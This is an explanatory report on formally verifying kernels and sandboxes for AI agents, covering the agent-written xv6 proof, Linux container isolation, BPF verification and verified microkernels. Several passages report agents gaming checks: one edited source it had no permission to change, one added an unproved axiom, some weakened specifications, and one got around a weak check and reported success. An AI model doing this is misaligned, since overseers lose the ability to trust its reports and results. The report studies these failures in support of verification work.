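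Every cycle therefore ends either with the invariant intact or with a trap. A trap is the only way user code can gain privilege, and user code cannot change the settings that determine where execution goes after a trap. After a trap, the processor is in privileged mode at the start of the kernel's handler, with the page table and trap settings unchanged. A separate proof shows that the handler is safe for any trap cause and any register contents. The invariant holds again when the handler returns to the program, so the argument covers programs of any length.

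The first version of the invariant failed because it required the core to be active, and RISC-V has an instruction that lets an unprivileged program put its core to sleep. This is harmless in xv6, because the next timer interrupt wakes the core and returns control to the kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich extended the invariant to allow a sleeping core. They had not known that user code could put a core to sleep, so they would probably not have written a test for it.

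### Isolation without confidentiality

Kaashoek and Zeldovich list process isolation, kernel integrity and crash safety among the consequences of their kernel theorem. Isolation here means that a process cannot use its own instructions to read or write memory that belongs to the kernel or is private to another process. This is weaker than confidentiality, and they state that they have not proved noninterference.

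Unmodified xv6 could not satisfy a policy that forbids all information flows between processes. It allocates every process's memory from one list of free pages, so it leaks information in the same way as the pool that containers A and B shared earlier.

The theorem about user code also places no condition on what a process's memory contains, so a kernel could satisfy its invariant while giving a process a page that still holds another process's data. The more detailed specifications, which the agents used to verify programs such as the shell, do require newly allocated memory to contain zeros. That rules out this kind of leak, but nobody has proved that the kernel prevents all leaks between processes.

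The researchers have not proved any liveness property either. A kernel that hung at startup would satisfy the console theorem, since it would never print anything forbidden. They rely on a test, running xv6 in an emulator, to confirm that it does produce output. The kernel still halts deliberately when it runs out of certain resources, such as space for its records of files in use. An operator could therefore rely on the proof to protect the kernel, but not to keep two agents' data secret from each other or to keep the machine available.

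### A small sandbox

In the October version, Kaashoek and Zeldovich added a sandbox named after Linux's seccomp. A user can run any program under it, and the kernel refuses the program's requests to open, link or delete files, create directories or device files, or kill processes. The same restrictions apply to any process the program starts. The program can still allocate memory, start other programs, and read and write through file descriptors it inherited.

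The researchers proved the following about a program in this sandbox, whatever its code:

- The kernel's invariants continue to hold.
- The program changes no files, except through descriptors that it inherited.
- After the next reboot, the console behaves as specified again.

The program inherits access to the console and could leave a process running that prints a fake shell prompt, so a user could no longer trust anything on the screen. The proof records this as a "taint", a fact that remains true until the machine restarts. Until then, the theorem allows any console output.

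An operator would want more from an AI sandbox than this theorem guarantees. It does not rule out the program revealing data that it can read through an inherited descriptor. The researchers write that the blocked calls keep the program from affecting other processes, but that can only mean direct interference, because the program still shares the pool of free memory with them. The design also benefits from a very simple machine, whose only I/O and storage devices are serial ports and a disk. An agent that downloads packages needs a network, and the proof covers no network code.

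### What people did and what agents did

Kaashoek and Zeldovich chose the overall method and designed most of the important abstractions and invariants. The agents wrote the proofs and the text of the specifications. The surviving transcripts, which lack about 9% of the sessions, contain 6,058 prompts typed by the researchers, with a median length of 13 words. In most of them, the researchers just asked for a particular proof. In the longer ones, they told an agent which abstraction to use or rejected one it had proposed. Claude Code ran for 2,153 hours, and the subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers.

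The agents were poor at inventing abstractions. For the file system, they first wrote specifications about individual disk blocks, which grew too long and fragile to use. They could finish the proofs only after the researchers made them describe the disk as files and directories. They also struggled to decide which thread should own which data, but could usually complete a proof once someone had decided.

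When the researchers did not fully understand a problem themselves, an agent could spend days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof. They would then discard its work and restart with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project, including the theorem about arbitrary user code, took three attempts each. Reviews by other agents also helped. One agent spent about two days revising a design for the disk cache proof. Two more agents then reviewed the design in about ten rounds over a few hours, and the first agent finished the proof in a single pass of about two hours.

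The first proof of seL4's functional correctness took 11 person-years, about 20 times the effort of two people working for 102 days. This comparison somewhat overstates how much the agents helped, because Kaashoek co-wrote xv6 and both researchers had been publishing verified file systems since 2015. They could also use Iris and a ready-made model of the processor. But the xv6 proof covers several cores, devices and a file system, none of which the first seL4 proof included, so the agents probably account for much of the reduction in effort.

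The proof is also much longer than seL4's. Agents wrote about 1.27 million of the 1.6 million lines of Rocq, and tools generated the rest. Agents therefore wrote about 190 lines for every line of the kernel, compared with about 20 for seL4, although the total includes the framework and the proofs about user programs.

### Errors that Rocq accepts

Rocq checks that a proof establishes a given theorem about given code under given assumptions. If the code, assumptions or theorem is wrong, Rocq can still accept a proof that is of little use. Each of the three was wrong at some point in the project.

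Two of the errors arose when an agent tried to verify the function that allocates an inode, the record that describes a file on disk. The agent had to prove that no other process could access the new inode while the function briefly held no lock. On one attempt, it changed xv6's source so that the function did not release its lock. The researchers noticed because the agent had no permission to change the official copy of xv6.

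On another attempt, the agent added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. It appeared in an automatic report that the researchers had set up to list every axiom behind the main theorem. The finished theorem depends on three axioms. One is standard in logic, and the processor model needs the other two.

The agent had been trying to prove something false, because xv6 had a bug. When a process released the last reference to a deleted file, xv6 marked the file's inode as free slightly before dropping that reference. In between, another process could create a file with the same inode and delete it, and then neither process would free the inode, which could not be reused until the next reboot. The agent had worked around this bug without recognising it.

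The third error was in a crash-safety theorem, which was supposed to show that the file system survives a power failure. The theorem assumed that after every reboot the disk held its original contents, not what it had held when the power failed. Any file system would survive a crash that restored the disk, so the theorem was true but vacuous. Neither Rocq's proof checking nor a report of axioms would have exposed the mistake, because it was in the theorem's statement.

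An agent had recorded the problem in one bullet point of a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. They learned of it near the end of the project, when they asked an agent to confirm that all the projects were complete and to archive their documents. The agent replied that this one was unfinished. They have since corrected the theorem, but no systematic check had caught the error.

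Individual functions can have vacuous specifications too. If a function's precondition requires its caller to own the same piece of memory twice, no caller can satisfy it, so any code meets the specification. Early in the project, agents sometimes weakened a specification to make its proof easier. The researchers then put specifications and proofs in separate files, so that agents knew which files not to change.

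The final theorem gives stronger protection against such errors, because its proof has to combine all the functions and show that every invariant holds when the machine starts. This exposed a bug in the console driver. Agents had verified the kernel's own messages and the output of user programs separately, but each proof assumed exclusive control of the same hardware queue. The two proofs could not be combined, and in the real kernel the two kinds of output could overflow the queue.

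A reader who wants to know what the project has proved can therefore ignore most of the 1.6 million lines. The statement of the console theorem depends on 4,627 lines of the project's own definitions and about 21,000 lines that model the processor. About a third of the 4,627 lines describe the permitted output, and nearly all the rest describe memory and devices. These definitions could still contain an error like the one in the crash theorem. The reader also has to trust Rocq's proof checker and the programs that translate the processor model and the kernel's binary into Rocq.

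### The bugs

The project exposed ten bugs in the xv6 kernel and one in the search program `grep`, as well as errors in the hardware model and its tools. Four of the kernel bugs were in the file system, including the lost inode, and two of these could crash the kernel. The other six kernel bugs affected the scheduler, process management, program loading, the console driver and startup. Kaashoek and Zeldovich list no bug that let a program write to the kernel's memory. The `grep` bug made the program stop without warning at any line of 1,023 bytes or more and ignore the rest of its input.

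The program-loading bug is the most relevant to isolation. On RISC-V, the processor's cache of recently used instructions may lag behind the contents of memory. xv6 did not clear this cache when it loaded a program into memory that an earlier process had used, so the new process could execute instructions left over from the old one. Adding a single instruction fixed the bug. The xv6 developers had tested the kernel only in an emulator whose cache did not show this lag, so their tests could not reveal the bug. The September version of the proof could not reveal it either, because it did not yet model such a cache.

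### Language models on other systems

Other researchers have measured language models on narrower verification tasks. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests them on theorems from seL4's existing proofs. A model suggests the next step of a proof and Isabelle executes it. Other tools then discard any result they can find a counterexample to, and the search continues from the most promising of the rest. Zhang et al. trained a model to write the whole Isabelle proof at once. They counted a proof only if Isabelle accepted it and it contained no "sorry", a command that lets a step stand without proof, much as an added axiom would.

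*KVerus* presents a system for verifying Rust code. It collects the definitions and lemmas that a function depends on, prompts a model for a proof, and sends Verus's error messages back to the model if the proof fails.

| Task | Success rate | Earlier or simpler method | Proof checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 2,800 seL4 theorems, proved step by step | 77.6% | 40.3% for Isabelle's automatic prover | Isabelle |
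| 660 seL4 theorems, proved in one go | 51.7% | 27.1% for GPT-4, on a different selection | Isabelle |
| Rust functions that depend on several files | 51.0% | 4.5% for repeated prompting | Verus |
| Rust functions in a single file | 80.2% | 56.9% for AutoVerus, an earlier system | Verus |

Each success in the table is a machine-checked proof, though trusting the Verus proofs also means trusting an SMT solver. The two seL4 rates are not comparable, because the researchers chose different theorems. The higher rate also depends heavily on theorems with short proofs. He et al. proved only about 20% of theorems whose original proofs were longer than ten lines, and the theorems they proved account for 36.2% of all the lines of proof in their benchmark.

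The models in both seL4 studies also started from theorems, definitions and lemmas that people had already worked out. The agents in the xv6 project did badly at working these out. But the seL4 studies used models with at most about 7 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards, so larger models might do considerably better.

*KVerus* also produced proofs for 23 previously unverified functions in CortenMM, part of Asterinas, a kernel written in Rust. The kernel's developers reviewed and accepted the proofs, but some of the specifications were wrong and people had to repair them.

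Ding and colleagues gave up machine-checked proof to handle much larger programs. Their system, FM-Agent, uses a model to write each function's precondition and postcondition in English. It bases these mainly on how the function's callers use it, since a specification derived from faulty code may repeat the fault. In one compiler, a function failed to recognise some C keywords. A specification that a model wrote from the function's code contained the same mistake, but one based on its callers did not.

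The model then reasons in English about whether the code meets the specification. If it finds a possible bug, it gets up to ten attempts to write a test that triggers it, and FM-Agent reports only bugs that a test confirms. FM-Agent found 522 new bugs in AI-written systems of up to 143,000 lines, more than 20 times the size of xv6.

FM-Agent's bug reports are well supported because a test has triggered each bug. But finding no bug in a function does not prove that the function is correct. In a preliminary experiment, a model correctly predicted the output of small functions in 438 of 444 cases. If errors at that rate were independent, ten predictions in a chain would all be correct only about 87% of the time. FM-Agent also handles only sequential code, so it could not have found the race between two processes that lost xv6's inodes.

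## Why is there no proof for Linux containers?

Nobody has proved that Linux keeps two containers apart. People still have to decide what the theorem should state and find the invariants that make it provable, and they have barely started this work for Linux containers. Until recently, the labour of writing the proof was also enough to prevent one. Agents can now write proofs faster than any human team, so Linux's size and rate of change mostly affect how much a proof would cost.

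### The kernel has no container object

A hypervisor keeps a record of each virtual machine, so a theorem can refer to virtual machine A and its memory. The Linux kernel has no record of a container that a theorem could refer to in the same way. When runc starts a container, the kernel creates namespaces, a cgroup and a seccomp filter, and only the runtime treats them as a unit.

*Security of OS-level virtualization technologies* (2014) contrasts Linux's separate namespaces with FreeBSD's jails and Solaris's zones, where the kernel links every process to one structure that describes its container. Separate namespaces let Linux developers introduce isolation gradually and let each runtime use only the ones it needs.

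David Howells, a kernel developer at Red Hat, has twice proposed adding a container object to the kernel. Frazelle (2017), replying to his *Make containers kernel objects*, found the idea odd because people make containers in so many ways, and some don't use every namespace. In 2019 another developer, James Bottomley, objected that containers "don't exist in Linux as a single entity" and that everyone had agreed on this long ago. Howells (2019) replied that he had not been part of any such agreement.

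In the comments on *Containers as kernel objects — again* (2019), an article on the Linux news site LWN, one reader argued that a fixed definition of a container in the kernel would hinder experimentation. Another pointed out that Howells's proposed system call would still let its caller choose which namespaces to inherit. The kernel object would therefore have given verifiers a container to refer to, but no fixed definition of what it isolates.

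The nearest thing to an official specification is *OCI Runtime Spec v1.1* (2023), from the Open Container Initiative, a standards group. It covers a container's configuration, execution environment and lifecycle. According to the specification, runc, gVisor and Kata Containers all implement it, although they put the security boundary in three different places. A runtime can also follow the specification while giving a container the host's network, if the configuration specifies it.

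Version 1.1 of the OCI runtime specification changed the rule for when runtimes call certain start-up hooks "to match reality", meaning what runtimes already did. That makes sense for a compatibility standard, but a security theorem needs a specification that can show the code to be wrong.

### What namespaces are supposed to protect

Liu, Gong and Fonseca (2023) encountered this gap when they built KIT, a tool that tests namespaces for noninterference. KIT runs a program in one container twice, once after a program in another container has run and once without it, and compares the two results, which are the two sides of Goguen and Meseguer's equation.

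A difference between the two runs is a bug only if namespaces are supposed to protect the resource involved, and they protect many resources but not all. KIT's users therefore have to write a partial specification and refine it as false alarms appear. Of the 808 reports left after automatic filtering, 61 were false alarms, all involving resources that namespaces don't protect. Liu and colleagues ask for more detailed documentation of what the kernel isolates.

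Strict noninterference is therefore false for Linux containers even when the kernel works as its developers intended, so it can't be proved. For each leak, such as the machine-wide count of free memory, a verifier would have to either list it as permitted or change the kernel to remove it.

The rules are also spread throughout the kernel, since every subsystem that touches a protected resource has to check the caller's namespace. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in Linux 4.17 that revealed process IDs across a process-ID namespace. The flaw was in the inter-process communication subsystem, whose developers had overlooked that the namespace's rules applied there.

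Some rules also depend on one another. With a user namespace, for example, the privilege to reboot lets a process restart its own container but not the host, so a specification has to state which namespace each privilege applies to. Containers in the same Kubernetes pod usually share a network namespace but have separate cgroups, so the boundary of a container depends on the mechanism.

### Formal models of the parts

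Seccomp filters are the easiest part to specify. *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (2023) explains that a filter keeps no state between system calls and has at most 4,096 instructions. If a process has several filters, the kernel runs them all and applies the result with the highest precedence. A specification can therefore treat the filters as one mathematical function from a call to a decision. A proof about that function would establish which calls the filters allow, but not what those calls do.

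The kernel translates filters into eBPF, a newer form of the BPF language. Linux analyses eBPF programs from users for safety before accepting them. According to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), nobody had comprehensively investigated whether this analysis is sound, partly because its code changes so much in every release. Researchers had proved parts of it sound, including some of the arithmetic that tracks which values a variable may take, and Linux adopted some of that work.

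*Keel* (2026) replaces part of the analysis with a proof. Each program comes with a certificate of its safety, which a small checker in the kernel examines. Keel's developers used Claude Code and Gemini to help prove in Lean that the checker is logically sound, leaks no memory and uses time and memory at most proportional to the size of its input. They designed the checker as a drop-in replacement for an existing one, so it shows that a verified component can fit into Linux. However, Keel concerns the safety of BPF programs, not the separation of containers.

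Work on the other mechanisms is thinner:

- Security modules: *Runtime Verification of Linux Kernel Security Module* (2020) compares a module's behaviour with a formal access-control model while the system runs. This covers only the executions that actually occur.
- Namespaces: docs.rs' *Module isolation*, the documentation of a container runtime written in Rust, mentions a state machine for the life of a namespace that matches a model in TLA+, a language for describing systems as state machines. The state machine belongs to the runtime, and the kernel code that enforces the namespace is outside it.
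- Namespaces on another system: InferNode reports that exhaustive checks of its models found no violation of eleven invariants, but InferNode has its own namespaces, not Linux's.

Nobody appears to have published a formal model of Linux's cgroups, or of namespaces, cgroups, filters and a runtime working together. *Femto-Containers* (2022) describes a proof of isolation, checked in Coq and connected to C code, but its containers are small functions that run inside an interpreter on a microcontroller.

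### Size

Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, had 19.2 million lines of C and 89,000 of Rust, not counting blank lines and comments (daroc, *Lines by C vs Rust*, 2026). The whole source tree is much larger, at more than 43 million lines in Linux 7.2 (Linux Pro Magazine, *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2*, 2026). *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) reports that the tree doubled in a decade.

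No machine runs all of this code. Most of it supports processors and devices that a given server doesn't have, and AMD's driver alone has more than 6 million lines. There seems to be no published count for the part that goes into a typical cloud kernel. Li and colleagues' figure of more than two million lines for the Linux beneath SeKVM is far smaller than the full source tree, so it presumably covers only part of the tree.

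Early proofs about unmodified Linux code were much smaller. *Deductive Verification of Unmodified Linux Kernel Library Functions* (Efremov, Mandrykin and Khoroshilov, 2018) covers 26 functions that copy memory or handle strings. It fully proves 23 of them, but 11 of those needed additions to the specification language. Two more needed small changes to the source, and the tool's memory model could not support a complete proof of the last.

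seL4's first proof had about 24 lines for each line of C. The part of the xv6 proof that concerns the kernel itself has 724,667 lines, or about 109 for each line of code. At those rates, verifying a one-million-line subset of Linux would take between 24 million and 109 million lines of proof.

The number of lines is a poor guide to difficulty. After finishing their proof in Rocq, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had an agent port it to Lean, and the new version was about half as long and took a fifth of the time to check. Human effort matters more. By the square law that Heiser reports, a specification of size n takes effort proportional to n². If verifiers can split it into k equal modules and prove each separately, the total becomes

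k × (n/k)² = n²/k,

so the split divides the effort by k. The table applies this to the million-line subset, on the assumption that the specification grows in proportion to the code.

| | Scaled up from seL4 | Scaled up from xv6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original kernel | 8,500 lines | 6,657 lines |
| Original human effort | 11 person-years | 0.56 person-years |
| Proof of a million lines | 24 million lines | 109 million lines |
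| Human effort as a single module | 152,000 person-years | 12,600 person-years |
| Human effort in modules the size of the original kernel | 1,300 person-years | 84 person-years |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The xv6 column counts two people working for 102 days, and nobody has tested whether the square law holds when agents write the proofs. Even so, a large company could meet the bottom right-hand figure but not the one above it, so the project's feasibility depends on whether Linux can be divided.

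Heiser calls the 1/k saving highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications together would almost certainly be longer than the original one. If describing the interfaces doubled the length of each module's specification, the effort would quadruple, from 84 person-years to about 340. Heiser also notes that seL4 has little internal modularity, since its functions depend heavily on one another.

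The xv6 proof is more encouraging, since only 3,288 lines connect the separate proofs of its functions. But the specifications, abstractions and invariants that the functions share take up another 231,000 lines, nearly a third of the kernel-specific part. Container isolation is also hard to divide into separate proofs, because the namespace checks are spread across so many subsystems.

### Shared data, locks and memory order

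On a large server, dozens of cores may run Linux kernel code at once and work on the same data. Cores running xv6 also share data, on a small scale, and its proof needed 30 kinds of invariant for shared state, 13 of them for the file system.

Each invariant records a rule about which code may access which data. In xv6, one lock protects most of a process's record, but a different lock protects the field that identifies the process's parent. The function that frees a process changed this field while holding only the first lock. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the mistake because they could not prove that the function was allowed to write to the field. Linux has far more rules of this kind, many of which developers record only in comments, and a verifier would have to recover them all.

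Linux also avoids locks where speed matters. In a technique called read-copy-update, a writer prepares a new version of some data, switches a pointer to it, and frees the old version once no reader can still be using it. Readers take no lock, so two cores may briefly work with different versions. If `map` looked up a frame's owner in this way, it might read the old owner after the owner had changed. The invariant would then have to cover every version still in use and rule out the kernel reusing the frame too early. Iris can express such arguments, but people still have to work them out.

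Many processors add a further complication because they may perform a core's reads out of order. Suppose core 1 writes a message and then sets a flag, while core 2 reads the flag and then the message. If the hardware swaps core 2's reads, core 2 can find the flag set and still get the old message. A special instruction called a fence prevents this.

The first model behind the xv6 proof left out such effects. Tests on an emulator then produced results that the model did not allow, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich adopted one in which cores can delay writes and reorder reads. The disk cache proof that held up an agent for two days was part of this change. Arm processors can also reorder writes, which the new model still excludes.

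Concurrency is a more serious obstacle than size because agents handled it badly in the xv6 project. The xv6 proof was still finished, so concurrency does not make a proof impossible in principle.

Sharing also limits what a proof could guarantee. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (Anjali and Swift, 2025) measures isolation by how much workloads interfere with one another through shared kernel data. If container B has to wait for a lock while the kernel does work for container A, B runs more slowly and can learn something about A's activity. This can happen even if the locks are correct, and a theorem about a model without time would not cover the leak.

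### Change

Linux 7.0 came out on 12 April 2026, 63 days after version 6.19. *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (Corbet, 2026) reports 14,251 commits from 2,362 developers, excluding merges. That is about 226 a day. Version 6.19 had a similar total of 14,344 (Corbet, 2026, *Development statistics for 6.19*).

How much of a proof has to be redone after a commit depends on what the commit changes. If a developer makes `map` faster without changing its behaviour, only the proof of `map` needs repair. If `map` starts to return a new error code, its specification changes, and so may the proof of every function that calls it. If developers let two processes share a frame, `owner[f]` can no longer hold a single process, so the invariant has to change, along with the proof of every function that relies on it.

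The xv6 project gives a rough idea of the work involved. Kaashoek and Zeldovich measured 25 updates to new versions of the source, which together took 39.5 hours of agent time and 157 prompts. If commits to Linux 7.0 had taken as much work on average, about 15 agents running day and night could have kept up, with people typing some 1,400 prompts a day. The work would be less for a given server because many commits affect drivers it never uses. But the xv6 kernel is about 150 times smaller than the million-line subset, so each Linux update could take more work.

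These figures suggest that agents could handle routine changes. Changes to specifications and invariants are harder, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich found them the slowest part of their work. Most of the work for Linux would be revising existing proofs, but they also found that agents wrote new proofs more readily than they revised old ones, and tended to fall back on the earlier design.

An operator could avoid much of this by verifying one long-term release and staying on it. But these releases still get frequent security fixes, and the operator would have to choose between installing each fix immediately and waiting for its proof.

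### Drivers, modules and build options

A proof about a driver needs a model of its device. xv6 drives only serial ports, an interrupt controller and a disk, yet the models of these devices and the proof plans for their drivers take about 23,000 lines. The disk model was wrong at first because it handled requests strictly in order and the emulated disk did not. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to change the model, the driver's invariant and the proofs.

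Linux in a cloud virtual machine can run with only a few simple virtual devices, so an operator could leave out nearly all the drivers. A physical server needs drivers for its network cards and disks, and perhaps for graphics processors.

Loadable modules are kernel code that an administrator can add while the system runs. They have full privilege, so one unverified module could break any invariant. An operator can forbid modules or allow only verified ones.

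Filters are harder to do without. The xv6 proof relies on the kernel's code never changing after startup, but Linux normally compiles BPF programs, including the filters that container runtimes install, into machine code and runs it inside the kernel. A proof would therefore have to cover code that does not exist when the machine starts, which means verifying the compiler that produces it.

Linux also has thousands of build options, and just twenty independent on-off options give more than a million possible kernels. Nobody will verify them all, but a proof could cover a single build, as seL4's proofs apply only to particular configurations. A cloud company could choose one build of Linux for all its sandboxes. Other users would gain little from the proof unless they adopted the same build.

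### How much of this can AI do?

An optimist can argue that agents could write tens of millions of lines of proof for Linux and that, as with xv6, people would need to read only the final theorem and the definitions it uses. On this view, the remaining obstacles are the price of computing and the patience needed to supervise the agents.

That argument is persuasive for proofs, but less so for specifications and abstractions. *BODHI* (2026) cites a benchmark of 245 tasks in which a model must turn the C code of a Hyperkernel system call into a formal specification. The best of 12 models succeeded on 55.1% of the tasks at the first attempt. Newer models may well do better, but the task is easier than specifying Linux because Hyperkernel's developers designed its interface for verification.

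*Specula* (2026), which describes a system for building TLA+ models of existing software, reports that agents can write models that run and reproduce known bugs. But on their own, they often omit important behaviour, oversimplify concurrency and include states that the real system never reaches. They also cannot reliably choose how much detail a model needs without expert guidance.

Proof does not always expose such errors. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote and verified security software in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for proof. One verified encoder was correct for only one of its parameter sets. A function that derived encryption keys passed every proof obligation even though its data was in the wrong order. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

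Better models will probably make fewer of these mistakes. They could also search the kernel for every way one container can affect another and draft a policy from the results. But whether a container may see the whole machine's free memory is a choice, and it affects programs that already rely on that number. Kernel developers have argued about what a container is since at least 2017, and a model cannot settle that argument with a proof.

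The xv6 result that no user program can corrupt the kernel does not depend on a definition of a container, so the same theorem could be stated for Linux. Proving this for Linux would rule out the worst failure of a container sandbox, in which an attacker takes over the shared kernel. It would not rule out one container reading another's data through a missing namespace check.

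## What would it take to verify a sandbox that runs Linux programs?

A sandbox for Linux programs can be verified without verifying all of Linux. The proof has to cover the software that confines the agent's compilers and package managers, which can be separate from the software that runs them. Developers can verify critical parts of Linux, write a new kernel, reduce the amount of code at the sandbox boundary, or confine programs at compile time.

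### The chain of proof obligations

A complete proof of any sandbox has five links:

- Policy: the formal policy P permits what the operator intends and nothing else.
- Setup: given P, the runtime puts the kernel or hypervisor into a state that matches P.
- Enforcement: from any state that matches P, the kernel or hypervisor upholds P, whatever code the compartments run.
- Binary: the machine code does only what the source code allows.
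- Hardware: the real machine does only what the hardware model allows.

The last four can be written as formulas. Let u stand for any programs in the compartments and s for any starting state. Let source(s, u), binary(s, u) and chip(s, u) be the sets of possible behaviours of the source code, of the machine code on the hardware model, and of the real machine. The obligations are:

- setup(P) matches P
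- if s matches P, then source(s, u) satisfies P
- binary(s, u) ⊆ source(s, u)
- chip(s, u) ⊆ binary(s, u)

Together, the proofs imply that chip(setup(P), u) satisfies P for every u. Integrity carries over automatically from one proof to the next, but confidentiality carries over only if the enforcement proof uses the stricter form of noninterference that refinement preserves. The proofs can be combined only if they share the same policy, kernel version and hardware model.

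No formula covers the policy link, because the operator's intention is not a mathematical object. In Wang and Zheng's example of how this link fails, an operator wants an agent to reach one online service and writes a rule that allows the service's network address, but other services may share that address. The policy would then be wrong even if every later link held.

| Link | Where a proof exists | For a Linux container |
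| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | Nowhere, though people can prove consequences of a policy and review them | None |
| Setup | seL4's initialiser on 32-bit Arm | None |
| Enforcement | seL4, SeKVM, part of the Nitro Isolation Engine; xv6 for integrity only | None |
| Binary | seL4 on 32-bit Arm; the xv6 proof is about the binary itself | None |
| Hardware | Small processors designed for proof | None |

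Silver, an example in the last row, is a simple processor that Lööw and colleagues (2019) verified along with a compiler in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*. Nobody has done this for a server processor. seL4 on 32-bit Arm has the three middle links, but that configuration cannot host a Linux virtual machine.

### Proving parts of Linux

Linux already contains some verified code, much of it connected with BPF, the language of seccomp filters. The kernel compiles each filter to machine code, and a faulty compiler could turn a filter that refuses a system call into one that allows it. Nelson, Van Geffen and colleagues (2020), in *Specification and Verification in the Field*, built Jitterbug to verify these compilers. It uses an SMT solver to compare the effect of each BPF instruction with that of the machine code compiled from it. They wrote and verified a new compiler for 32-bit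 RISC-V, and found 16 previously unknown bugs in five compilers already in Linux. Linux adopted the new compiler and the fixes.

Other researchers have worked on the BPF verifier, the analysis that Linux runs before it accepts an eBPF program from a user. Despite its name, the verifier is an ordinary program that can contain bugs. For each register, it keeps a description of the possible values, made up of four intervals and a record of which bits are known. If a register holds a value between 2 and 6 and the program adds 10, the new interval is 12 to 16. An operation on descriptions is sound if the new description includes every value that can occur.

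Researchers used the Agni framework to prove this for the arithmetic and jump operations in Linux versions up to a 7.1 release candidate. But *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) explains that the theorem assumes at least one real value fits each description.

Suppose a register holds exactly 15, and the program branches if it holds at most 10. The program can never take that branch. An older BPF verifier used only the register's interval, say 0 to 15, and narrowed it to 0 to 10 for the branch. The known bits still gave 15, so combining the two produced an impossible interval, with a minimum of 15 and a maximum of 10. The verifier then treated the register as if it could hold any value and continued analysing code that could never run.

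This led Linux to reject safe programs, though it did not make accepted programs unsafe. In one outage, a whole Kubernetes cluster lost connectivity because the kernel rejected valid networking programs after a reboot. Agni's theorem was true throughout, but it did not cover branches that no execution can take.

Vishwanathan and colleagues wrote a function that finds the next value, above a given one, that fits the known bits. If the interval runs from 5 to 11 and only 4 and 12 fit the bits, the function returns 12 when given 5. Since 12 is outside the interval, no value satisfies both constraints, and the BPF verifier can skip the branch. They verified the function with Lean and Z3, and Linux now includes it.

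The BPF verifier also rejects some safe programs because it tracks registers separately. If a program writes 800 − n bytes starting at position n of an 800-byte buffer, the write always ends at byte 800. But the BPF verifier tracks only that the position and the length are each between 0 and 800. Those ranges would allow a write that ends at byte 1,600, so it rejects the program. The certificates that *Keel* checks supply the missing proof. Keel's developers found 13 bugs in the unverified checker it replaces, some of which could make the kernel accept unsafe programs. Keel accepted every valid test certificate that the old checker did, plus 16 more, and ran 1.3 times as fast. It still relies on the C compiler being correct and on the BPF verifier generating the right condition for each certificate to prove.

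Researchers have started to prove properties of Linux's Rust code too. *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes a Lean proof about Binder, the driver that passes messages between Android apps. It shows that, whatever bytes an app sends, the code that decodes them returns either a valid object or an error and never halts the kernel with a panic. The tools that translate the Rust code for Lean could not handle one data type, so the team replaced it with an array of 40 bytes and made the compiler check that the sizes and positions matched the original. The proof does not yet cover the rest of the driver. The first translation tool handled every language feature in the kernel's roughly 92,000 lines of Rust, so the method may extend to more of that code, but Rust makes up only about 0.2% of Linux.

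This approach keeps full compatibility because the result is still Linux. But the proofs do not establish isolation, because a faulty driver could still overwrite the verified filter compiler or its output. Enforcement remains unproven until a proof covers everything that can write to kernel memory.

### Writing a kernel for proof

Atmosphere is a microkernel written in Rust and verified with Verus. In *Atmosphere*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) proved that the microkernel's code refines a specification of every system call, and that it is memory-safe and does not leak memory.

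Unlike Linux, Atmosphere has a container object, a group of processes with a guaranteed share of memory and processor cores. A new container's memory comes out of its parent's quota, and the kernel counts the records it keeps for each container against that container's quota. These quotas are a hierarchical version of the fixed quotas that solved the ten-page problem earlier.

The isolation proof concerns a particular arrangement in which containers A and B may run any code, and both may communicate with a third container, V, which runs a small verified service. The proof shows that A and B share no frames or communication endpoints, and that no system call by either can change this. It also shows that a call by A changes neither what B can observe nor the result of B's next call.

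That last condition, as Chen and colleagues word it, is weaker than Rushby's. Suppose a call by A sets a hidden bit, and a call by B copies that bit into B's memory but always returns zero. A's call changes nothing that B can observe, and B's next call returns zero whether or not A set the bit. But B can then read A's bit from its own memory. Rushby's step consistency rules this out because it requires two states that look the same to B to still look the same after B acts. The Verus theorem may be stronger than its description, but a reviewer would need to check.

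Atmosphere runs on several cores, but a lock lets only one core execute kernel code at a time. Other cores can still use a page table while that core updates it, as in the SeKVM example. Chen and colleagues therefore model each write to a page table as a separate step and prove that each write changes at most one mapping.

The Atmosphere kernel needs comparatively little proof, partly because its proofs about trees avoid induction, which such proofs normally need and SMT solvers are bad at. They keep the permissions for all the nodes of a tree in one flat map, so a statement about every node needs no recursion. Atmosphere's page table has 4.4 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 13.3 for a similar one in NrOS, another kernel that uses Verus.

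Operators would still have to trust Verus, Z3, the Rust compiler, the boot loader and about 3,000 lines of Rust, including the code that configures the IOMMU. Atmosphere also relies on part of Rust's core library. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* describes a public Rust Foundation contest that pays people to verify such code. The isolation proof does not cover timing, and a long system call by A can delay B because both need the same lock.

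The main obstacle is compatibility. Atmosphere has its own system calls, so an agent's Linux programs would not run on it without another layer of software.

Asterinas, by contrast, puts Linux compatibility first and leaves proof for later. It is written in Rust, whose compiler cannot check code marked `unsafe`, which every kernel needs to control hardware. Peng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Asterinas*, confine this code to a core called OSTD, about 14.0% of the kernel. The rest, including drivers and file systems, is safe Rust. A mistake there should not corrupt kernel memory if OSTD, the compiler and the core hardware work correctly. The evidence for OSTD came from testing it with a tool that detects forbidden memory operations as the code runs.

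The Asterinas project now wants to verify OSTD. LWN calls the combination of a small verified core and Linux compatibility a radical departure from earlier verified kernels. The project's *Towards Practical Formal Verification for a General-Purpose OS in Rust* (2025) describes initial work on page tables with the security company CertiK. The most substantial published result is about the memory manager that Zhang, Xu and colleagues present in *CortenMM* (2025).

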